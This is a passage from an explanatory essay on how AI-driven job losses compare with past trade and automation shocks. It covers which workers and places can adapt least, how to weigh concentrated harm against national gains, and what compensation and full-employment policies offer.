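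Other critics question the precision of the estimates. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2019) showed that the usual standard errors are too small because they treat two distant furniture towns as independent evidence, even though the same imports hit both.

Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) used a model of the whole American economy to estimate the national effect of Chinese competition. In the model, it eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007, but the country as a whole gained the equivalent of about 0.2% of consumption. That gain is worth $100 a year to a household that spends $50,000, while a displaced worker who earned $40,000 and loses 15% of it is $6,000 a year worse off.

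These results are compatible with the local ones, because a country can gain on average while some of its towns lose. In the 2021 paper, a substantial fraction of commuting zones ended up poorer even with generous estimates of the benefit from lower prices. The critics have a good case against adding up the local estimates into a national total, but they have done much less to weaken the finding that exposed places and workers fell behind others.

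### How far AI resembles these cases

The biggest difference is that most of the measured loss so far is among young people whom firms did not hire. The estimates of 15% to 25% describe long-serving staff who lose their jobs, so they apply to few of the people affected. They would apply more widely if employers moved from leaving posts unfilled to closing whole departments.

The closest precedent for beginners is what happened to the telephone operators' successors, which is fairly encouraging. In the payroll records, growth in less exposed occupations has already replaced about two-thirds of the jobs that 22–25-year-olds lost in exposed ones. But Manning and Aguirre cite studies in which people who entered the labour market during recessions had persistently lower earnings. They also report that young men who lost their jobs earned 18.3% less at first and 9.1% less after five years, a smaller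 lasting loss than older workers usually suffer.

The telephone case is also less reassuring because AT&T automated one job, and would-be operators could become typists and secretaries, whose work was expanding. Those occupations are now among the most exposed to AI. More than half of the young workers in ADP's sample were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If employers cut back in many of these occupations at once, young people will have to find work in a smaller part of the economy, much of it lower paid. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that operators were a small share of all workers compared with the share AI could affect. But they argue that AI, unlike the mechanical switch, will not simply replace people in every task, and that few occupations today are likely to disappear as abruptly.

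Location seems to help workers exposed to AI. Many of them live in large cities, where displaced workers usually lose less because there are more employers. Brookings notes that clerical and administrative jobs are not especially concentrated in particular places, so a displaced office worker may still find plenty of openings nearby, unlike a furniture worker whose town had little besides furniture factories.

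Job losses that are spread evenly across places also have a disadvantage. When one region declines, a worker can in theory move to another where employers still want her skills, but moving won't help a payroll clerk if AI reduces the demand for payroll clerks everywhere. This probably matters less than it seems, because trade shocks did not push many people to move, and they reduced migration both into and out of the affected places.

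The losses may also be less evenly spread than the exposed jobs. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell furthest in the West, and California's benefit claims from these occupations rose most sharply in the Bay Area. So far, rich cities with large technology sectors seem to have lost the most, and they are very unlike the mill towns that competed with China. However, a long slump in technology hiring could explain much of this pattern.

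### Which exposed workers and places can adapt least

Manning and Aguirre tried to measure how well people in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs. They scored 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of American workers, on four things:

- the typical worker's savings, not counting a home, a car or a business, and after subtracting debts such as credit card balances
- how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, giving more weight to large and growing ones
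- how densely employed the areas are where its workers live
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

They put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and ranked the occupations from 0 to 100. If an occupation ranks at 14, 86% of workers are in occupations with a higher capacity to adapt. They measured exposure to AI with the Eloundou scores.

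| Occupation | AI exposure | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37 | 155,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries outside law, medicine and executive offices | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
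| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 58% | 11 | 170,000 |

Of the 37.1 million US workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt to losing a job. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of all workers, are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. They are mostly clerical and administrative staff, and Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86% of them are women.

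A high score suggests that workers who lose their jobs have savings and skills to fall back on. Web developers rank near the top, so one who loses her job probably has more of both than a municipal clerk. A high score does not mean that a job is safe. The number of web developers, for example, has been falling.

The 6.1 million workers are spread fairly evenly across the country. They make up 3.9% of workers in the average metropolitan or small urban area, and between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine areas out of ten. The share is highest, at up to 6.9%, in places where universities and government offices employ many clerks: college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma; state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois; and small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. It is 2.9% in San Jose and 3.1% in Seattle.

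If employers cut a quarter of these vulnerable jobs everywhere, an area of 50,000 workers with the highest share of them would lose about 860 jobs, or 1.7% of its total. An average area of the same size would lose about 490, or 1.0%. That gap is much smaller than the one between a furniture town and a town without factories. Public employers may also be slower to cut staff than private ones, which would help state capitals and college towns.

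The index has several weaknesses. It gives all clerks in an occupation the same score, regardless of their age, savings, debts or location. It counts a young workforce as an advantage, although young workers have borne most of the losses so far. It also uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections to identify growing occupations, although customer service jobs have already fallen much faster than projected.

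Its evidence also comes mainly from layoffs that hit one firm or area while related jobs elsewhere survived. Manning and colleagues warn that the scores may mislead if AI affects a cluster of similar occupations together. A payroll clerk has skills similar to those of a bookkeeper, an insurance clerk and a receptionist, so the index counts her skills as transferable. If employers need fewer people in all four jobs, she will have to compete with workers from the other three for the remaining posts, or take work that uses few of her skills.

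## When should concentrated harm count for more than the national rate?

A payroll clerk who has to compete with bookkeepers and receptionists for the remaining posts adds one person to the unemployment count. So does a student who spends four weeks looking for a summer job. Whether a government should give the clerk's loss more weight depends on values as well as measurement. The argument for doing so has four premises:

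1. Two economies can have the same unemployment rate even though the losses fall very differently.
2. A large loss to one person is worse than the same sum spread thinly over many people.
3. Local losses feed on themselves, so a lost job does more harm where many people are already out of work.
4. The people who gain from a change rarely compensate the people who lose.

If all four are true, a government that judges AI's effect by the national unemployment rate alone will underestimate the harm.

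The national unemployment rate doesn't show whether job losses are concentrated in particular occupations or places. If 0.1% of the US labour force, about 171,000 people, lost their jobs, the rate would rise by the same amount whether the losses were spread evenly across the country or all fell in one metropolitan area with a million workers. In the second case, 17% of that area's workforce would be out of work.

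### One large loss against many small gains

Suppose 100 people have equal incomes, and a new technology raises 99 of the incomes by 1% and cuts the other by 70%. Total income rises, because the gains add up to 99% of one person's original income and the loss is only 70%. But a dollar probably matters more to the person who lost most of her income than to the 99 who gained a little. Economists often allow for this by adding up the logarithms of incomes instead of the incomes, so that an extra dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income.

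change in the sum of logs = 99 × ln(1.01) + ln(0.30) = 99 × 0.00995 − 1.204 = −0.22

By this measure the group is worse off. If the unlucky person loses 50% instead, the sum rises by 0.29 and the group is better off. The threshold is a loss of about 63%, or just under 50% with a stronger weighting in which a dollar counts four times as much for someone with half the income.

| Loss to one person | Change in total income | Change in the sum of logs | Change with the stronger weighting |
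|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +0.84 | +0.82 | +0.80 |
| 50% | +0.49 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| 70% | +0.29 | −0.22 | −1.35 |

A 70% loss is possible, since at least one translation agency cut a subtitler's rate by that much, but long-serving workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs typically end up with lasting earnings losses of 15% to 25%. If well-being is measured by the logarithm of income, a 15% loss to one person counts for only 8% more than the same sum taken equally from all 100 people, whereas a 70% loss counts for 71% more. A concentrated loss is therefore worse than a thinly spread one, but the difference is small for a typical displaced worker and large for people who never return to steady work.

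The reasons for giving more weight to people with less can lead to different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* distinguishes the factual claim that extra money adds less to a richer person's well-being from Derek Parfit's moral claim, known as the priority view, that helping people matters more the worse off they are. Harry Frankfurt argued instead for giving priority only to people below some threshold. On his view, a clerk who can no longer pay her rent has a claim to priority, but a software developer whose income falls from $150,000 to $75,000 may not.

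Giving more weight to poorer people can also count against displaced workers. If welfare is measured by the log of income, the developer's $75,000 loss is offset when 174 households on $25,000 each save $100 because software has become cheaper, a total of only $17,400.

Such sums also leave out part of the harm, because they depend only on how many people have each income, not on who has it. If a clerk and her neighbour swap incomes, the sum of logs does not change, even if the clerk has lost a career that took her twenty years to build. The sums also omit the higher death rates that followed mass layoffs in Pennsylvania.

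### Could the winners compensate the losers?

In the example with a 70% loss, the 99 winners could cover the loser's whole loss by each giving up about 0.7% of their income, and they would still be about 0.3% better off than before. The change therefore passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay.

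Economists wanted such a test because many had stopped believing that anyone could compare one person's happiness with another's. Without those comparisons, they could approve only changes that harm nobody, and almost every policy harms somebody. Kaldor's example was Britain's 1846 repeal of its tariffs on imported grain, which hurt landowners and made bread cheaper. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes Kaldor's view that whether to compensate the landowners was "a political question" rather than one for economists.

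One flaw is that both a change and its reversal can pass the test, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Ann prefers one loaf and one bottle of wine to two loaves, and Ben prefers one of each to two bottles.

| | Ann has | Ben has |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 loaves | 1 bottle |
| After the change | 1 loaf | 2 bottles |

The change helps Ben and hurts Ann. It passes because Ben could give Ann almost a whole bottle, leaving both better off than before. But going back also passes, because Ann could then give Ben almost a whole loaf, leaving both better off than after the change.

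Feldman explains that this contradiction can't arise if relative prices stay the same, as cost-benefit studies usually assume they do. That assumption is reasonable when one insurer replaces its claims clerks, but it would be much less so if AI made written work almost free while nursing cost as much as ever.

The more serious objection is moral. The test is needed only when the winners don't compensate the losers, because everyone gains if they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the mere possibility of compensation "a meager consolation". The test also favours the rich, who can afford to pay more for what they want.

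Defenders of the test reply that nearly everyone gains from a long series of changes that pass it, even though some people lose from each one. This argument is strongest when the losses fall on different people each time. A 55-year-old clerk who loses her occupation has little time left to benefit from later changes, and the people displaced first may be displaced again.

### Compensation in practice

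Trade Adjustment Assistance is the main American attempt to compensate workers for a change that benefited the country as a whole. It began in 1962 and gave money for training, help with finding work, and an income during training to workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. The Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) reports that the programme has served more than 5 million workers since 1974 and certified over 100,000 a year as eligible. Benefits averaged $13,000 for training and $23,000 in income support.

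Long-serving workers displaced when unemployment is below 6% lose about 1.4 years of pay over the next two decades, or $56,000 for someone who earned $40,000 a year. The income support would cover about two-fifths of that loss, or about two-thirds with the training money included. But the workers certified to receive this help made up only about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million people employers lay off or dismiss each year.

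The aid also depended on political bargaining. Congress had historically renewed it along with the president's authority to negotiate trade deals, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Regulations Removed* (2026). Its legal basis lapsed in two stages in 2021 and 2022, and the department has been unable to certify new groups of workers since July 2022. It also had to refuse aid to workers it had already certified if they still had their jobs on the cut-off date, including about 1,925 at Electrolux in Tennessee.

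By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering an estimated 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that the department could not legally conduct. Representative Linda Sánchez introduced a bill in March 2026 to restore the programme with better benefits. The bill will probably struggle in Congress, according to the Independent Media Institute's *Why Congress Needs to Bring Back Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2026), an article that supports it.

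Even a restored programme would not help people displaced by AI, because it requires foreign competition to be the cause of the job loss. At its most generous it covered some service workers, so a call-centre agent might have qualified if her employer moved her job to Manila, but not if it replaced her with a chatbot, even though she would have lost the same pay. If aid were tied specifically to AI, officials would have to decide in each case whether AI was responsible, which researchers struggle to do even for whole occupations.

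Benefits that do not depend on the cause of a job loss avoid this problem. Unemployment insurance is one and, in practice, the disability system is another. Austin, Glaeser and Summers (2018), in *Jobs for the Heartland*, found that men aged 25 to 54 who had been out of work for over a year and lived alone received almost $10,000 a year in public support, three-quarters of it from disability insurance. The winners therefore partly compensate the losers through taxes. But this support covers basic living costs rather than what the worker lost, and a displaced worker who finds a job at lower pay gets little or none of it.

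Several economists want to prepare broader measures. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes insuring workers against disruption from AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues for helping workers now, even though the pace of job losses is uncertain.

### Losses where many people are already out of work

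Austin and colleagues also tested whether the same loss of jobs does more harm where many people are already out of work. In 2016, over 35% of men aged 25 to 54 in Flint, Michigan, had no job, compared with 5% in Alexandria, Virginia.

They predicted each area's job growth from its mix of industries and how fast those industries were growing elsewhere in the country. If an area has 20% of its jobs in insurance, which is shrinking by 5% nationally, and 80% in industries growing by 1%, its predicted growth is −0.2%. Using predicted growth excludes most local causes of job losses, such as a badly run city government. The same predicted change in jobs affected men's joblessness about 60% more in an area where 30% of men were already out of work than in one where 10% were.

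Chinese imports gave a similar result. The same increase in imports per worker raised joblessness among men about 70% more in the tenth of commuting zones where joblessness was already highest, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no difference. A third test, based on military spending, found a larger effect in high-joblessness states over one year but no reliable difference over two or three. The three economists call their results "far from definitive". The pattern is plausible, though, because a displaced worker can probably find another employer nearby in Alexandria but may not in Flint.

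Joblessness also costs other people money. Men without work receive about $4,900 a year more in public benefits than low-paid working men and pay about $800 less in tax. Austin and colleagues assume that half of the disability payments would continue if the men found jobs, which reduces the extra benefits to about $3,200 and the total cost to taxpayers to $4,000, or 21% of a low-paid man's wages. Adding $2,900 for the parents and other relatives who support some of these men brings the cost to $6,900, or 36% of those wages. The economists admit that these figures are debatable, but by their estimates 1,000 jobless men cost others between $4 million and $6.9 million a year.

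Job losses can lead to further losses only if one person's joblessness also makes other people's more likely, which it could do by reducing spending in local shops or weakening the stigma of not working. Studies of Chicago neighbourhoods cited by Austin and colleagues found evidence of such effects. Another study found that unemployed people are less unhappy when more of the people around them are also unemployed, and that those who suffer most are more likely to find work later. Having jobless neighbours may therefore make people less likely to find work, because being unemployed distresses them less.

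How much job losses hurt local shops depends on what people earned before. Long-term jobless men living alone spend about $20,700 a year, against $28,100 for low-paid working men living alone. Austin and colleagues conclude that moving men from joblessness into low-paid work would do little for local demand. But the average working man living alone spends $43,500, so a town that loses well-paid office jobs could lose much more local spending than one that loses low-paid jobs.

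This evidence gives little reason for extra concern about the AI losses seen so far in the San Francisco Bay Area. Austin and colleagues think subsidising employment makes little sense there, because the economy is strong and a housing shortage limits growth. The evidence matters more for places with high joblessness, such as Flint, where even a small cut in clerical jobs might leave more people permanently out of work.

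### Political effects

Local job losses can also change how a whole country votes. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, with Kaveh Majlesi, found that American counties facing more competition from Chinese imports swung towards Republican presidential candidates relative to other counties. More exposed areas also elected less moderate members of Congress. Mostly white areas became more likely to choose conservative Republicans, and mostly minority areas became more likely to choose liberal Democrats. Austin and colleagues cite this research when they describe economic divisions between places as the backdrop to political ones.

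The voting studies suggest that people react to losses around them even when the country as a whole gains. The studies compare places, so they do not show how any displaced worker voted, and a change in voting is not a harm in itself. But it also affects the people who gained, since voters in places that lost out may elect politicians who reverse the economic change. Linking worker aid to trade deals was one way for Congress to make those deals easier to accept.

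Job losses from AI may have different political effects from those caused by trade, because voters can't blame a foreign country as easily and many exposed jobs are in large, mostly Democratic cities. But a low unemployment rate has not reassured people. Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, notes that 70% of Americans fear AI will reduce job opportunities, even though the unemployment rate is 4.1%.

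### The case for full employment

Sperling sees full employment as the best protection for workers. In his November 2026 essay *On AI*, he criticises plans to share AI's profits through equal payments to everyone. He argues that they undervalue the dignity and social connection of work, ignore how full employment raises wages, neglect work the country needs, such as care, and are likely to crowd out spending on new jobs. According to Irwin and Brown, he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

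Sperling points to the New Deal, the US government's response to the Great Depression. Unemployment was 24.9% in 1933. President Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that cash payments could cost much less than work programmes, but he chose the programmes. Sperling reports that participants in one of them, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives.

If Sperling is right that people value work beyond their pay, money can't easily compensate those who lose their jobs. That weakens the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the winners would have to pay them more than their lost wages. It also strengthens the case for keeping the whole labour market tight, so that displaced workers can find other jobs.

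Two pieces of evidence support him. The Upjohn Institute's *More than money* reports that a 10% increase in job openings per resident raises the chance that a worker moves to a better job by about 11%. About three-fifths of the improvement in job quality came from people changing jobs, and the rest from better conditions in the jobs they moved to. Research on mass layoffs also found that workers displaced when unemployment was above 8% lost 2.8 years of pay, compared with 1.4 years when it was lower. For a worker on $40,000, the difference is $56,000, while benefits from Trade Adjustment Assistance average $36,000. A strong national labour market could therefore be worth more to a displaced worker than the main programme that compensates her.

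But a low unemployment rate does not by itself show that the labour market is strong in this sense. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr judged that unemployment was close to its long-run level, although job creation had been near zero for a year (Barr, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). Unemployment can stay low when few people lose their jobs and few find new ones, but displaced workers then have little choice of jobs. Sperling's argument depends on employers competing for workers, so vacancies and job-finding rates are better evidence for it than the unemployment rate.

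Changes in what people buy and how goods are made will always shrink some occupations. DiMartino Booth quotes the British economist William Beveridge, who wrote in 1944 that this happens in every progressive society. Agriculture's share of American workers fell from 80% to 90% in the eighteenth century to less than 2% today, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. If governments had protected every farm job, the country would have stayed poor.

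The farm example supports letting occupations shrink, but only gradually. Agriculture's share of employment fell by less than half a percentage point a year on average, slowly enough for many farmers' children to choose other work. Beveridge's standard also protects individuals, because he defined full employment partly as the certainty that a displaced worker would soon find her old job open again or "a new job that is within one's powers". A low national rate would not meet that standard if displaced payroll clerks could find only jobs they were unable to do.

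Cheaper services also benefit many people who never appear in a study of displaced workers. AEI's *The End of Work* argues that cheaper tools raise demand and, over time, employment and real wages. More people make film special effects today than before computer graphics, for example. A migrant who can translate her lease without paying anyone gains from the same software that leaves a translator without clients. These gains are a good reason not to block the technology, but whether the people who enjoy them should help compensate the translator is a separate question.

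Aid to a struggling area can leave its residents worse off than direct help would. Austin and colleagues warn that subsidies may encourage people to stay in or move to places with few jobs. Landlords may also capture much of the benefit, because people bid up local house prices. The aid also misses most poor people, since state of residence explains only about 1% of the variation in men's incomes, and even much smaller areas explain less than 7%. Some past schemes cost a great deal per job created, according to Harvard Magazine's *The argument for geographically targeted economic interventions*.

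The worry that aid keeps people in place is weaker than it used to be, because Americans now move much less. At least 6% of the population moved to another county each year from 1950 to 1992, compared with at most 3.9% each year from 2008 to 2016. Austin and colleagues prefer aid that rewards work to general payments. They suggest larger wage subsidies in areas with high joblessness. Money from existing benefits could fund these subsidies, so they would not have to make the area more attractive to newcomers.

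### Gross disruption and net unemployment

The arguments for full employment and for counting concentrated harm can both be right, because they concern different quantities. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the economist Guy Berger separates gross disruption (all the changes in which jobs exist and who does them) from the net effect on unemployment. He is reasonably confident that AI will cause significant gross disruption, often with falling wages and costly transitions for the people affected. He is also reasonably confident that it will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as at least as bad as 2009–13 and longer lasting. He thinks recessions will remain the main cause of changes in the national unemployment rate.

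Berger expects a long series of changes, sometimes rapid within one occupation but staggered across the economy. Such losses would barely raise national unemployment, as when a single occupation shrinks slowly. If AI displaced 0.5% of the labour force each year for 20 years, and each displaced worker took five months to find a new job, about 17 million jobs would disappear, but the national unemployment rate would be only 0.2 percentage points higher.

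Berger advises against trusting confident predictions about the labour market, including his own. He thinks AI's average effect has been very small so far. His distinction would still be useful if his forecast were wrong, because even a country with mass unemployment would need to know which occupations and places had lost the most jobs.

### Which decisions need which figures

The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it needs national figures. It can't lower borrowing costs only for Flint or for employers of payroll clerks. If it cut rates every time an occupation shrank, it could cause inflation in places that already have too few workers. Congress needs national figures for the same reason when it decides whether to cut taxes or raise spending to end a recession, though neither institution should rely on the unemployment rate alone.

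Most decisions about who needs help require more detail than the national rate provides. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI's effects will be uneven and that policy should be targeted accordingly.

| Decision | Figures it needs |
|---|---|
| Interest rates and national stimulus | National unemployment, employed share of adults, vacancies and job-finding rates |
| Where to subsidise employment | Share of adults without work in each area |
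| Which occupations to train people for | Hires and departures by occupation and area |
| How much to compensate displaced workers | Each person's earnings before and after the loss |
| Whether to help beginners | Hiring of young people, including those who have never had a job |

Local figures are useful when losses are concentrated in one place, as furniture factory losses were. They would miss much of the harm if AI displaced a few clerks in every town, because no town's figures would change much. Occupational figures would show that loss, and wage records that follow individuals would show whether the clerks' earnings had recovered.

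Concentrated harm deserves the most extra weight when people lose around half their income or more for a long time, live where work is already scarce, and nobody compensates them for the loss. A developer in San Francisco who finds a similar job within three months meets none of these conditions, and the national rate is a fair guide for cases like hers. A 58-year-old clerk in a town with few employers who gives up looking for work after a year could meet all three, and the unemployment rate no longer includes her because she has stopped looking.
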